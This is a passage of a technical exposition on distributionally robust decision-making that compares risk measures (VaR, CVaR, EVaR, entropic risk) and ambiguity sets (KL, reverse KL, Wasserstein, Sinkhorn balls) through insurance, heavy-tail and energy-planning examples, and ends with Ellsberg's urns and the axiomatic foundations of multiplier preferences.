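For a normal loss at α = 0.05, VaR, CVaR and EVaR lie 1.64, 2.06 and 2.45 standard deviations above the mean. They can be much further apart for a skewed loss. For the risky option at α = 0.2, VaR is 0, CVaR is 5 and EVaR is 8.65. A KL ball limits only the average log ratio, so the worst model can multiply the probability of the bad outcome by 8.65, while the CVaR set allows a factor of at most 5.

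The conversion between α and ρ also shows that the usual levels in finance imply large balls. The conventional α = 0.05 corresponds to a radius of 3.0, which is large enough to make the loss certain in the insurance example. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.905, which no bank would use as a VaR level. The levels used in risk management are therefore a poor guide to how much to distrust a model.

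EVaR also falls after some improvements that leave VaR and CVaR unchanged. In *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017) take a normally distributed loss and subtract a fixed amount from every outcome below its VaR. VaR and CVaR stay the same because neither depends on how small those losses are. EVaR falls, unless the KL ball is so large that EVaR already equals the largest possible loss.

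### Convex and coherent risk measures

Much of the literature compares risk measures by the axioms they satisfy. Here R(L) is the risk of a loss L, and L′ is another loss.

- **Monotonicity:** if L is at most L′ in every outcome, then R(L) ≤ R(L′).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a sure loss c raises the risk by c, so R(L + c) = R(L) + c.
- **Convexity:** for any a between 0 and 1, R(aL + (1 − a)L′) ≤ aR(L) + (1 − a)R(L′). Mixing two positions is never riskier than the average of their separate risks.
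- **Positive homogeneity:** R(kL) = kR(L) for any k ≥ 0, so doubling a position doubles its risk.

A convex risk measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity. A coherent one also satisfies positive homogeneity. Artzner and co-authors introduced coherence in 1999, using subadditivity, R(L + L′) ≤ R(L) + R(L′), instead of convexity. The two conditions are equivalent for a positively homogeneous measure.

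| Property | Entropic risk (fixed λ) | EVaR (fixed ρ) | CVaR | VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Translation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convexity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Positive homogeneity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Adds up over independent losses | yes | no | no | no |

VaR can penalise diversification. At α = 0.15 the risky option has a VaR of 0, since it loses money only 10% of the time. Half shares in two independent copies lose money 19% of the time, and their VaR is 5. Ben's entropic risk instead falls from 1.69 for one whole copy to 1.30 for the two halves.

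The entries for entropic risk and EVaR follow from their form. Each is a maximum over models Q of E_Q[L] minus a penalty that doesn't depend on L. The penalty is λ × KL(Q||P0) for entropic risk, and for EVaR it is zero inside the ball and infinite outside. Averages under a fixed Q satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance, and subtracting the penalty and taking the maximum preserves both. Convexity holds because a maximum of affine functions is convex. Positive homogeneity requires the penalty to stay the same when multiplied by any k > 0, which is true of EVaR's penalty but not of λ × KL(Q||P0), so only EVaR is positively homogeneous.

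Föllmer and Knispel explain that convex risk measures in general have this form under mild continuity conditions, with some penalty on each model, and that the coherent ones are those whose penalty is always zero or infinite. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that in DRO, minimising a worst-case expectation is essentially the same problem as minimising a coherent risk measure.

### Doubling the stakes

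The insurance example shows the effect of positive homogeneity. If the loss doubles to 20 and the price of insurance doubles to 4, Anna's worst expected loss also doubles, to 5.14, and she still buys insurance. Ben's entropic risk more than triples, from 1.69 to 5.51, so he now buys the insurance he declined at the original stakes. He changes his mind once the stakes reach about 1.33 times their original level.

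The series explains the jump, because doubling the stakes doubles the mean term, quadruples the variance term and multiplies the skewness term by eight. Equivalently, the entropic risk of kL at λ is k times the entropic risk of L at λ/k, so doubling the stakes has the same effect on Ben's choice as halving his λ.

λ is therefore an amount of money. Someone who switches from pounds to pence must multiply λ by 100 or risk making different decisions, while ρ has no units and so needs no conversion. A λ that is sensibly cautious for a household's insurance will be almost meaningless for a government's.

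If λ is supposed to express doubt about P0, I think it is unreasonable for caution to grow with the stakes, and the example shows why.

Ben's worst model has a loss probability of 0.257 at the original stakes and 0.52 at double stakes, and its divergence from P0 rises from 0.1 to 0.55. The divergence of 0.1 came from twenty past cases with two losses. A sample of twenty would show two losses or fewer about 8% of the time if the loss probability were 0.257, but only about once in nine thousand samples if it were 0.52. Doubling the stakes gives no new evidence about how often the equipment fails, so it can't make a loss probability of 0.52 more credible.

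The objection to positive homogeneity is that doubling a loss can more than double the harm. A loss of 20 may bankrupt a firm that could absorb a loss of 10. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) cites market liquidity as a reason, since a very large position can be hard to sell, which makes its risk grow faster than its size. According to *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) (ρ here is a risk measure, not a radius), economists questioned positive homogeneity from the start, and their doubts led to the theory of convex risk measures. Föllmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, find coherence less compelling than convexity because coherence requires every multiple of an acceptable position to be acceptable.

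That requirement has odd results when the decision maker can choose the size of a position. Suppose someone offers to pay Anna and Ben 3 per unit to take on the risky option, with all units losing together. Anna's worst expected loss is 2.57 per unit, so her expected gain is at least 0.43 per unit, and she wants as many units as she can get. With a thousand units, she could lose 10,000, less the 3,000 she received. Ben stops at about 1.2 units. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* shows that a regulator who imposes a positively homogeneous measure can't rule out in advance that investors will escape the limit in this way, unless the measure is as conservative as the largest possible loss.

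A decision maker can respect both arguments, because they concern different things. She can build the extra harm of large losses into L, for instance by counting a bankrupting loss of 20 as 60, and use a KL ball for her doubts about the model. Her caution then grows with the stakes, while the set of models she takes seriously stays the same. If she used λ for both purposes, she couldn't adjust one without the other.

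Föllmer and Knispel also describe a hybrid that keeps the divergence penalty but excludes all models outside a KL ball. With λ = 8.81 and ρ = 0.1, it gives 1.69 at the original stakes, the same as Ben's measure. At double stakes it gives 4.26, compared with 5.51 for Ben's, because the ball limits the loss probability to 0.257.

### Adding up independent losses

Entropic risk is additive for independent losses, unlike EVaR. If L and L′ are independent under P0, the average of exp((L + L′)/λ) is the product of the averages of exp(L/λ) and exp(L′/λ), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Someone with a fixed λ can therefore judge a new risk without considering the risks they already hold, provided these are independent of it.

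This has a drawback for an insurer, which loses the usual benefit of pooling independent risks. With λ = 8.81, it needs 1.69 per contract, whether it holds one or a million. *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios* (Föllmer and Knispel, 2011) compares this with a KL ball of fixed radius ρ around the distribution of the whole portfolio. With the ball, the premium per contract falls towards the nominal expected loss as the number of contracts n grows. The excess is roughly σ√(2ρ/n), where σ is the standard deviation of each contract.

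KL divergences add up over independent contracts, so a ball of radius ρ around the joint distribution leaves each of n identical contracts a share of ρ/n. The premium per contract therefore equals the EVaR of a single contract at radius ρ/n. At ρ = 0.1, the premium is 2.57 for one contract, 1.45 per contract for ten and 1.14 per contract for a hundred. Under the entropic risk measure with a fixed λ, each contract's worst-case loss probability stays at 0.257, and the total divergence grows with the number of contracts.

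Because of additivity, an insurer can't lower its premium per contract by taking on more contracts alone, but insurers can lower it by sharing risks with each other. *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (2016) considers n equally cautious agents who split a pool evenly, and finds that the pool behaves as if λ were n times larger. If ten insurers with λ = 8.81 share ten contracts, the premium per contract drops from 1.69 to 1.05.

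Whether the ball's falling premium is sensible depends on how the model might be wrong. If errors are unrelated across contracts, some loss probabilities will be too low and others too high, and a large portfolio averages them out. But an insurer that has misjudged a type of equipment covered by all its contracts has made the same mistake in every one. A loss probability of 0.257 in each of ten contracts has a joint divergence of 1.0 from the nominal model, far outside a joint ball of radius 0.1, although it is exactly as plausible as it was for a single contract. As the portfolio grows, the ball therefore gives less protection per contract against an error that pooling can't reduce.

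One remedy is to state the doubt about the common loss probability separately. Föllmer and Knispel extend their analysis to a set of reference models and show that, under suitable conditions, as the insurer sells more contracts, the premium per contract falls only to the highest expected loss under any of those models. With the two engineers' loss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, that limit is 3 per contract.

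## What a KL ball leaves out: unseen outcomes, heavy tails and distance

Every model in a KL ball is a reweighting of P0, which makes the worst case easy to compute but limits the errors the ball can represent. If P0 gives an outcome zero probability, so does every model in the ball, whatever its radius. KL divergence also doesn't account for how far apart outcomes are, so confusing a loss of 10 with a loss of 11 counts the same as confusing it with a loss of 1,000. If P0 has a heavy tail, the worst-case expected loss is infinite at any positive radius.

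### Outcomes missing from the data

Reweighting can't raise a probability of zero, so every Q in the ball is absolutely continuous with respect to P0. This matters when P0 is the empirical distribution, which gives each outcome its share of the past records and everything else zero, but is harmless when P0 is a fitted density that covers every possible outcome. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, point out that an outcome can have positive probability without appearing in a finite dataset, so the ball may exclude many models that could have produced the data. For example, an event with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of being absent from twenty independent records.

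Suppose the insurance also covers floods, which cost 100 and don't appear in the twenty records. At ρ = 0.1, the worst expected loss of going uninsured is still 2.57, as if floods were impossible. Enlarging the ball can raise that loss to at most 10.

The analyst can add floods to P0 by hand, but the result then depends on a probability that nobody has estimated. Adding floods with a nominal probability of one in a thousand raises the nominal expected loss only from 1 to 1.10, but it raises the worst expected loss from 2.57 to 4.89, because floods have a probability of 3.6% under the worst model. At one in a million, the worst expected loss is 2.70 and the worst flood probability is still 0.6%. KL divergence depends on the ratio q/p only through its logarithm, so a model in the ball can have a flood probability thousands of times the nominal one if the nominal one is tiny, but not if it is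 zero.

Statisticians often fill such gaps with Laplace smoothing, which adds the same small count to every category. Kurihara, Yamakawa and Izunaga (2026), in *A Unifying View of Distributionally Robust Optimization for Probability Smoothing*, observe that this gives every unseen category the same probability, regardless of how it relates to the categories in the data. For example, if neither a minor leak nor a catastrophic flood had occurred, both would be treated as equally likely.

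### The reverse ball and its dual

The reverse KL ball, which puts P0 first in the divergence, can add unseen outcomes without any change to P0. To find out how much probability it can add, let Q give a total of ε to outcomes that P0 rules out. The remaining outcomes have total probability 1 − ε under Q, so Jensen's inequality gives

−KL(P0||Q) = E_P0[log(Q/P0)] ≤ log E_P0[Q/P0] = log(1 − ε).

The divergence is therefore at least −log(1 − ε), with equality when Q scales down the probabilities of all the seen outcomes by the same factor. Setting this bound equal to ρ gives the largest possible ε, 1 − exp(−ρ), which is about 9.5% at ρ = 0.1.

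Kuhn and colleagues describe Huber's 1964 contamination model from robust statistics, in which a share of the data comes from an arbitrary other distribution. The reverse ball of radius 0.1 contains all such mixtures of P0 with up to 9.5% of any other distribution.

The worst case again reduces to a search over one number, but the formula contains a logarithm of the loss instead of an exponential. Let M be the largest loss that any outcome could bring, seen or unseen, and take any α above M. Since α − L is positive everywhere, dropping the unseen outcomes can only lower its average under Q. Jensen's inequality then gives

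log E_Q[α − L] ≥ E_P0[log(Q/P0)] + E_P0[log(α − L)] ≥ −ρ + E_P0[log(α − L)].

Rearranging turns this into an upper bound on E_Q[L], and the smallest such bound is exact:

worst expected loss = minimum over α ≥ M of { α − exp(−ρ) × exp(E_P0[log(α − L)]) }.

If the best α is above M, the worst model multiplies each nominal probability by a factor proportional to 1/(α − L). The first-order condition for α holds exactly when this model lies on the boundary of the ball. If the best α equals M, the reweighted probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder goes to the worst unseen outcome. Van Parys and colleagues also limit the search for α by showing that the best α is at most (M − exp(−ρ)m)/(1 − exp(−ρ)), where m is the nominal expected loss.

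For the original insurance problem, without floods, α must lie between 10 and 95.6. The best value is 13.9, which gives a loss probability of 0.282 and a worst expected loss of 2.82 for the reverse ball, compared with 2.57 for the KL ball. When the radius is large, the KL ball has the higher worst expected loss. At ρ = 2.303 it is 10, because the KL ball includes a distribution under which the loss is certain. The reverse ball's is 9.46, because every distribution in it leaves some probability of no loss.

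With floods on the list of possible outcomes, M is 100 and the worst expected loss jumps to 10.46. Almost all of the increase comes from a flood probability of 9.5%. If a flood could cost 1,000, the worst expected loss would be 96. The reverse ball therefore needs a credible upper limit on losses, and its answer is roughly proportional to that limit when the worst outcome is unseen. For an unbounded loss the answer is infinite, even when P0 is a normal distribution, for which the KL ball gives a finite m + σ√(2ρ). (Van Parys and colleagues' statistical argument for the reverse ball, which holds for bounded losses, belongs with the guarantees against disappointment.)

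### Why heavy tails make the worst case infinite

The KL formula assumes that the loss has a light right tail, and Hu and Hong prove that this assumption can't be weakened. For example, let L follow a Pareto distribution with P0(L > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, so that its expected value is 2. Let Q draw from P0 with probability 1 − ε, and from P0 restricted to losses above t with probability ε. The divergence of Q from P0 is at most ε log(t²), and losses above t average 2t, so the second draw contributes 2εt to the expected loss. A ball of radius ρ = 0.1 therefore allows ε = 0.1/log(t²). With t = 10,000, ε is 0.0054 and the contribution is 109. With t = 1,000,000, ε is 0.0036 and the contribution is about 7,200. The contribution keeps growing with t because ε shrinks only as 1/log(t), so the expected loss has no upper bound within the ball.

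With an exponential tail, P0(L > t) = exp(−t), placing probability ε beyond t uses about εt of the KL budget ρ and contributes ε(t + 1) to the expected loss. If the whole budget is used this way, the contribution stays close to ρ for large t. Lognormal losses have a heavier tail, so the contribution grows without bound as t increases, even though all their moments are finite.

Switching to another common distance doesn't necessarily help. Hu and Hong show that if some function of a distance never exceeds the KL divergence, every ball in that distance contains a KL ball, so its worst case is infinite too. This applies to the Hellinger, total variation, Kolmogorov, Lévy and Prokhorov distances. For instance, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 contains the KL ball of radius 0.02.

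The problem is easy to miss in practice because any finite sample has a largest loss and so gives a finite estimate. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with the same Pareto distribution in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*. They estimate the worst-case CVaR over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, using a KL radius of 0.02. The nominal CVaR is 12.65. With ordinary samples of 500 to 6,000 draws, the worst-case estimates range from 10 to 44, which looks like sampling noise. When they draw more of the sample from the tail and correct the weights, a standard way to improve accuracy, the estimates range from 107 to 71,323.

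Combining a KL ball with strong risk aversion can cause a related problem. The previous section's suggestion was to build the extra harm of large losses into L and use the ball only for doubts about the model. If the loss is normally distributed and harm grows exponentially with it, harm is lognormal, and its worst-case expected value over the ball is infinite. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the entropic risk measure has an infinite worst case over a KL ball around a normal distribution.

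### Repairs for heavy tails

Hu and Hong suggest adding upper and lower bounds on the likelihood ratio W. An upper bound alone makes the worst case finite whenever the nominal mean is finite. If no probability may grow by more than a factor of 5, the worst expected loss in the Pareto example is at most the CVaR at α = 0.2, which is 4.47, for any radius. But the user then has to justify the bound as well as the radius, and Hu and Hong expect that computing the worst case may need simulation.

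The other repair is to penalize large ratios more heavily. KL belongs to a family called φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ(W) under P0. For KL, φ grows like W log W. A polynomial divergence uses a φ that grows like W^p, for some p > 1, and the worst expected loss is then finite if the loss has a finite moment of order p/(p − 1). In the Pareto example all moments below the second are finite, so p = 3 gives a finite worst case (it needs the moment of order 1.5), but p = 2, the chi-square case, does not. With p = 3, Jin and colleagues' tail-weighted estimates ranged only from 24 to 34.

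The table gives their results for worst-case CVaR. The same entries hold for worst-case expected loss, because the CVaR of a non-negative loss is at least its expected value and at most 1/α times that value.

| Divergence | Normal | Weibull | Lognormal | Pareto | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | finite | depends on shape | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Polynomial, p > 1 | finite | finite | finite | depends on p | depends on p |
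| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Polynomial divergences achieve this by excluding models that a cautious analyst may want to include. Jin and colleagues show that if P0 is a Weibull distribution, a polynomial ball, unlike a KL ball, contains no Weibull distribution of the same scale with even a slightly heavier tail.

They therefore design divergences to fit the tail of a particular P0. For a lognormal P0, the user picks a number d > 1. Continuous loss distributions with a finite moment of order d then have finite divergence, so a large enough ball includes them, and the worst-case CVaR stays finite. Jin and colleagues apply this to a trader who hedges a one-year stock option, pays a fee at each trade, and minimises the average of the worst 5% of hedging errors. The trader does best with about 100 trades when there is no ambiguity, and with about 220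 when the radius is 0.1. The method relies on knowing how heavy the tail of P0 is, which is often the hardest thing to estimate.

### Wasserstein balls

None of these divergences depends on the distance between outcomes. Suppose the true distribution of repair costs has a density and P0 is the empirical distribution of past costs. The true distribution gives zero probability to each recorded cost, and P0 gives zero probability to all other costs. The true distribution is therefore outside both the KL ball and the reverse ball at every radius, even if each recorded cost is within a penny of a typical one.

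The Wasserstein distance does count how far probability moves. A transport plan says how much probability to move from each outcome z to each outcome z′, and its cost is the total of probability moved times distance d(z, z′). The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, and the Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every Q within distance r of P0. Its worst case also has a dual, which Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state for general transport costs:

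worst expected loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E_P0[ maximum over z′ of (L(z′) − λ d(z, z′)) ] }.

Here an imaginary opponent moves each record z to a worse outcome z′ and incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance. If the outcome is the amount of money lost, moving probability raises the expected loss by exactly the distance moved, so the worst expected loss is the nominal one plus r. This is 1 + r in the insurance example and 2 + r in the Pareto example, so the worst case stays finite despite the heavy tail. Adding floods to the list of possible outcomes doesn't change the worst expected loss, because a flood loss of 100 is ten times as far from no loss as a loss of 10.

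This protection depends on how fast the loss grows. If the loss is the square of the outcome, the opponent can move probability r/t over a distance t and add about rt to the expected loss, so the expected loss again has no limit as t grows. A distance that grows with the square of how far the probability moves would prevent this.

The KL and Wasserstein balls also add different safety margins. For small radii the KL margin is √(2ρv), which depends on how variable the loss is. The Wasserstein margin depends on how sharply the loss responds to a change in the outcome. Its radius r is in the units of the outcome, whereas ρ has no units. With r = 1.57, the worst expected loss is 2.57, so insurance at a price of 2 is worth buying. If the loss and the price both double but r stays the same, the worst expected loss is 3.57 and the decision maker declines insurance at 4. If her doubt is about proportional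 errors in the recorded losses, she should double r too.

Distance also helps with unseen categories. In Kurihara and colleagues' version, the analyst sets a distance for moving probability between each pair of categories, so an unseen category close to common ones can receive more probability than a remote one. In their language example, an unseen phrase made of related words should be more likely than one made of unrelated words.

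### Sinkhorn balls

With a finite set of records, the worst model in a Wasserstein ball is typically discrete, which may be unrealistic for quantities such as demand. (The worst model in a KL ball has a density whenever P0 does.) Sinkhorn balls address this by adding a KL term to the cost of the transport plan, which favors plans that spread probability out. In *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use this approach, which they credit to Wang and co-authors, to choose decisions from observed features, such as stock orders based on the weather.

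The worst model in a Sinkhorn ball replaces each record with a cloud of nearby outcomes and applies exponential tilting within each cloud. This tilting again requires a light-tail condition, and Zhang and Wang show that the worst case is infinite without it. But the condition applies to the noise in each cloud, so it can hold even when the records are heavy-tailed. A Sinkhorn ball can also be empty if its radius is too small, because even the closest model with spread-out outcomes is some distance from the data.

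### Two ways to combine KL with transport

Birrell and Shen study a combination of the KL and Wasserstein approaches, in which Q is formed by reweighting the records and then moving them. The KL divergence from the first step plus the transport cost from the second must stay within the radius. The dual is the KL formula with each loss L(z) replaced by the inner maximum from the Wasserstein formula. They need both steps for adversarial training, where a classifier must handle images that an attacker has slightly altered. An altered image isn't in the training data, so reweighting alone can't produce it.

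Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, instead require that a weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence from P0 to the same Q be at most the radius. Every model in this set must therefore satisfy both a KL limit and a Wasserstein limit. The KL limit rules out unseen outcomes, and the Wasserstein limit keeps the worst case finite in the Pareto example. The two-step set, by contrast, contains a whole KL ball and a whole Wasserstein ball, so it can add unseen outcomes and has an infinite worst case for heavy-tailed losses.

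Shen and colleagues want this restriction because Wasserstein balls can greatly exaggerate rare events. In their illustration, electricity demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, and 4 has a probability of 1%. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15 can move a probability of 0.075 from 2 to 4, which raises the probability of 4 to 8.5%. The best amount of extra generating capacity then triples, from 0.5 to 1.5. With a weight of 0.97 on KL, they report a worst-case probability of 4.79%. This isn't comparable with the 8.5%, because the distribution they report has a weighted sum of only about 0.04. At a radius of 0.15, the new set would allow a probability of at least 10%. KL prevents exaggeration only when its radius is small, as the flood example also showed.

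The main experiment avoids this problem by setting each radius from resampled data at the same 95% confidence level. It uses ten years of wind, solar and demand data to plan wind, solar and storage capacity for a five-node network. One scenario represents days of extreme renewable scarcity.

| Result | Wasserstein set | Weighted-sum set |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability of the extreme scenario (2.2% in the data) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
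| Investment and worst-case operating cost, million yuan a day | 0.832 | 0.717 |
| Wind capacity, MW | 74.7 | 83.6 |
| Solar capacity, MW | 33.7 | 17.4 |
| Storage energy, MWh | 55.5 | 27.7 |
| Cost on normal test days, million yuan a day | 0.160 | 0.146 |
| Unmet demand on extreme test days, MWh a day | 166.4 | 165.2 |

The lower planned cost is weak evidence, because it mostly reflects a less pessimistic forecast. The results on the test days are stronger evidence. The new plan cost 8.5% less on normal days and left slightly less demand unmet on extreme ones, despite having half the storage. On a 118-node network, the weighted-sum set reduced the exaggeration of the extreme scenario from 22-fold to 4.5-fold, but the solution time rose from 22 minutes to an hour.

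It is less clear that the combination produced this result. As the weight on KL approaches 1, the worst-case probability of the extreme scenario falls further, to 3.6%, so a plain KL ball might have done as well or better, but Shen and colleagues did not test the plan it would give. Their set also contains only scenarios in the data, so it offers no protection against a wind drought worse than any on record.

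### Matching the set to the doubt

The decision maker should choose the set based on the error they fear. The last column is for the case where the loss is the outcome itself.

| Set | Doubt that it suits | Pareto example |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | The list of outcomes is right, but their frequencies may be wrong | infinite |
| Polynomial or tailored divergence | The same, with heavy-tailed losses | finite for a suitable choice |
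| Reverse KL ball | The list may be incomplete, but the largest possible loss is known | infinite |
| Wasserstein ball | Recorded values may be slightly wrong or may drift | finite |
| Sinkhorn ball | The same, when the true distribution is smooth | finite |
| Weighted sum of KL and Wasserstein | The list is right, and the data give rough frequencies even for rare events | finite |
| Two-step combination | Frequencies and recorded values may both be wrong | infinite |

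In the insurance example, the twenty records show the size of an equipment loss but leave its probability uncertain, so a KL ball is a reasonable choice for equipment. The records contain no information about how often floods happen, so every set that includes floods relies on a judgement from outside the data about a nominal probability, a largest loss or a distance. An engineer's estimate of how often the river floods would help more than a better divergence.

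## Pessimism as a preference: ambiguity aversion and its axioms

Someone who has found the right set of models for her doubts still needs a reason to judge each option by the worst model in that set. Decision theorists look for that reason in axioms about people's choices. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the worst-case formula that follows from them. This work grew out of a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

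### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, but the player isn't told the mix in the unknown urn. A player picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the usual result that most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn but strictly prefer to bet on the known urn.

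No single probability and utility function can produce these choices. Let p be the player's probability of red in the unknown urn. A bet on red there is worth p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(0), and a bet on black is worth the same expression with the weights swapped. The player is indifferent between the two, so p must be one half. Each bet is then worth ½u(100) + ½u(0), the same as a bet on the known urn, which leaves no reason to prefer the known urn. Greater risk aversion can't explain the preference either, because a different u changes both values equally. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

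Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, work with Ellsberg's other version, which has one urn and three colours. The urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. The typical player prefers a bet on black to a bet on red. The same player prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which is sure to have 80 winning balls, to a bet on "black or yellow". The first choice implies that black is more probable than red, and the second implies the opposite.

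The second pair of bets is the same as the first, except that yellow wins instead of losing. L. J. Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the standard defence of expected utility, ruled out switching preferences because of such a change. Under his sure-thing principle, if two options have the same result whenever some event happens, changing that shared result should not change which option a person prefers. Hansen and Sargent point out that Savage's system also left no place for the economist Frank Knight's older worry about misspecified models, since anyone who obeys the axioms has one probability distribution and acts on it.

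### Putting a charge on each model

We can describe Ellsberg's player by letting her consider many models. Options here bring utility u, which she wants to be high, so her worst model is the one with the lowest value. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini gave axioms in 2006 for a broad class called variational preferences, in which the value of an option is

minimum over Q of { E_Q[u] + c(Q) }.

The penalty c(Q) limits the influence of implausible models. Particular choices of c(Q) give several better-known preferences, including the maxmin expected utility that Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced in 1989 and the constraint and multiplier preferences that Hansen and Sargent introduced in 2001.

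| Preferences | Charge for model Q | Matching risk measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | zero for P0, infinite for all others | expected loss |
| Maxmin expected utility | zero in a chosen convex set, infinite outside | coherent |
| Constraint | zero in a KL ball, infinite outside | EVaR |
| Multiplier | λ × KL(Q\|\|P0) | entropic |
| Variational | any convex charge whose lowest value is zero | convex |

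Constraint preferences are therefore a kind of maxmin expected utility, and all the preferences in the table are variational. Multiplier preferences with a finite λ are not in the maxmin class, just as the entropic risk measure is convex but not coherent.

Multiplier preferences explain the two-urn choices. Let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, let P0 give each colour in the unknown urn a probability of one half, and let λ = 1. A bet on the unknown urn is worth

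−log(½ × exp(−1) + ½ × exp(0)) = 0.38,

while a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, because the player has no doubts about its contents. Under the worst model, a bet on red wins with probability 0.27, and the charge for using that model adds the other 0.11. The worst model for a bet on black instead gives black a probability of 0.27. The player is pessimistic about whichever colour she has bet on, which is how she can prefer the known urn without favouring either colour.

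### Strzalecki's theorem, axiom by axiom

Strzalecki asked which choices would show that someone has multiplier preferences. The options he considers assign a result to each state of the world, such as the colour of the ball. A result may be a lottery with known odds, like a coin toss. He uses eight axioms.

- Weak order: the person can compare any two options, and her preferences are transitive.
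- Weak certainty independence: suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets her chosen option or a sure $10, and she chooses f over g. She must still choose f if the $10 becomes $50. Only the sure prize changes, not the odds of the toss.
- Continuity: a slight change in the odds of a mixture never reverses a strict preference.
- Monotonicity: if f gives a result at least as good as g's in every state, she likes f at least as much.
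- Uncertainty aversion: if she is indifferent between f and g, she likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either.
- Nondegeneracy: she strictly prefers some option to another.
- Weak monotone continuity: if she prefers f to g, she still does after f's result changes on an event that is small enough. This matters only when there are infinitely many states.
- The sure-thing principle, applied to options whose results may be lotteries.

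The uncertainty aversion axiom introduces pessimism. In the urn example, the player can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black. She then wins with probability one half whatever the ball's colour, so the toss is worth 0.5, although each bet alone is worth 0.38.

The first seven axioms give variational preferences. Strengthening the second, so that the odds of the toss may change as well as the sure prize, gives maxmin expected utility. In the language of risk measures, the stronger axiom adds positive homogeneity. Strzalecki proved that adding the sure-thing principle to the original seven instead gives exactly the multiplier preferences, provided that at least three separate events matter to the person's choices. Those choices then determine P0 uniquely, and they determine λ once the utility scale is fixed.

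None of the eight axioms mentions KL divergence or a logarithm. To see where these come from, start with the sure-thing principle, which together with the other axioms lets each state contribute separately to an option's value. The person therefore ranks options by E_P0[φ(u)], for some increasing function φ. Weak certainty independence implies that adding the same utility k to every result never changes her ranking. Replacing φ(x) with φ(x + k) must therefore leave all her choices alone, which requires

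φ(x + k) = α(k) × φ(x) + β(k)

for some positive α(k) and some β(k). Differentiating with respect to x shows that each step of size k multiplies the slope of φ by the same factor, so φ is either linear or exponential. Uncertainty aversion makes it concave, which leaves φ(x) = −exp(−x/λ) or a straight line. Ranking options by the average of −exp(−u/λ) is the same as ranking them by −λ log E_P0[exp(−u/λ)], and the Donsker-Varadhan identity turns this into a minimum over models with a KL penalty.

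The theorem needs three events because, with only two, the sure-thing principle adds nothing to monotonicity. If two options agree on one event, monotonicity already ranks them by their outcomes on the other.

Strzalecki also concludes that KL is the only divergence whose penalty always satisfies the sure-thing principle. A chi-square penalty, for instance, must violate it somewhere, and so must a KL ball. In one example, there are three equally likely states and the ball has a radius of 0.1. Option A gives utility 0.45 in the first two states, option B gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and both give the same result in the third. If that shared result is 0.45, A is worth 0.45 and B only 0.30. If it is −10, A is worth −5.31 and B −5.30, so B ranks higher. Raising the probability of the −10 state uses most of the divergence the ball allows, so the worst-case model can shift less probability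 from the second state to the first, which would hurt B. A KL penalty with a fixed λ sets no such limit, and the ranking stays the same whatever the shared result.

It would be odd, though, to defend KL with both the sure-thing principle and Ellsberg's evidence, since the three-colour choices violate that principle. If the states are the three colours, multiplier preferences can't produce those choices. A plain KL ball can't either when P0 gives black and red equal probabilities, because it then treats the two colours alike.

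The solution is to let the states be the possible compositions of the urn. A bet on black then wins with probability one third in every state, while a bet on red wins with a probability between 0 and two thirds, depending on the state. Doubt about the composition therefore lowers the value of the bet on red only. Likewise, "red or yellow" wins with probability two thirds in every state, but the probability for "black or yellow" varies. The sure-thing principle still holds across compositions. But the analyst now decides, by choosing the states, which probabilities the person may doubt. This choice also changes the value of a bet. In the two-urn example, if all 101 compositions of the unknown urn are equally likely and λ is still 1, a bet on that urn is worth 0.46 instead of 0.38.

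### Doubt about models or dislike of risk?

Because of φ, if every result is a definite prize, with no coin tosses or known urns, a person with multiplier preferences makes the same choices as someone who trusts P0 completely and has the utility function −exp(−u/λ). The QuantEcon lecture notes *Risk and Model Uncertainty* list the two as separate kinds of preference even though they give every plan the same value. So an economist who sees only what people pay for shares can't tell whether they distrust their models or are unusually averse to risk.

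Strzalecki's answer is to observe how the same person bets on two sources of uncertainty. We can measure her aversion to risk from bets with known odds, and any additional aversion from bets with unknown odds. Suppose she has $100 of wealth and can win another $100 by guessing a colour. She would swap a bet on the urn with known odds for $45.71 in cash, and a bet on the urn with unknown odds for $35.81. If her utility is a power of her wealth, the first amount implies that it is the square root, and the second then implies that λ = 5. If we had only the second amount, we could explain it by assuming that she has no doubt about models and a relative risk aversion of about 1.7 instead of 0.5.

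Strzalecki suggests using such experiments to measure λ in individuals and comparing the results with macroeconomists' calibrated values, which are often based on how easily one could distinguish two models using data. His second theorem does not require known odds, only two sources of uncertainty that the person treats differently, such as a familiar market and an unfamiliar one.

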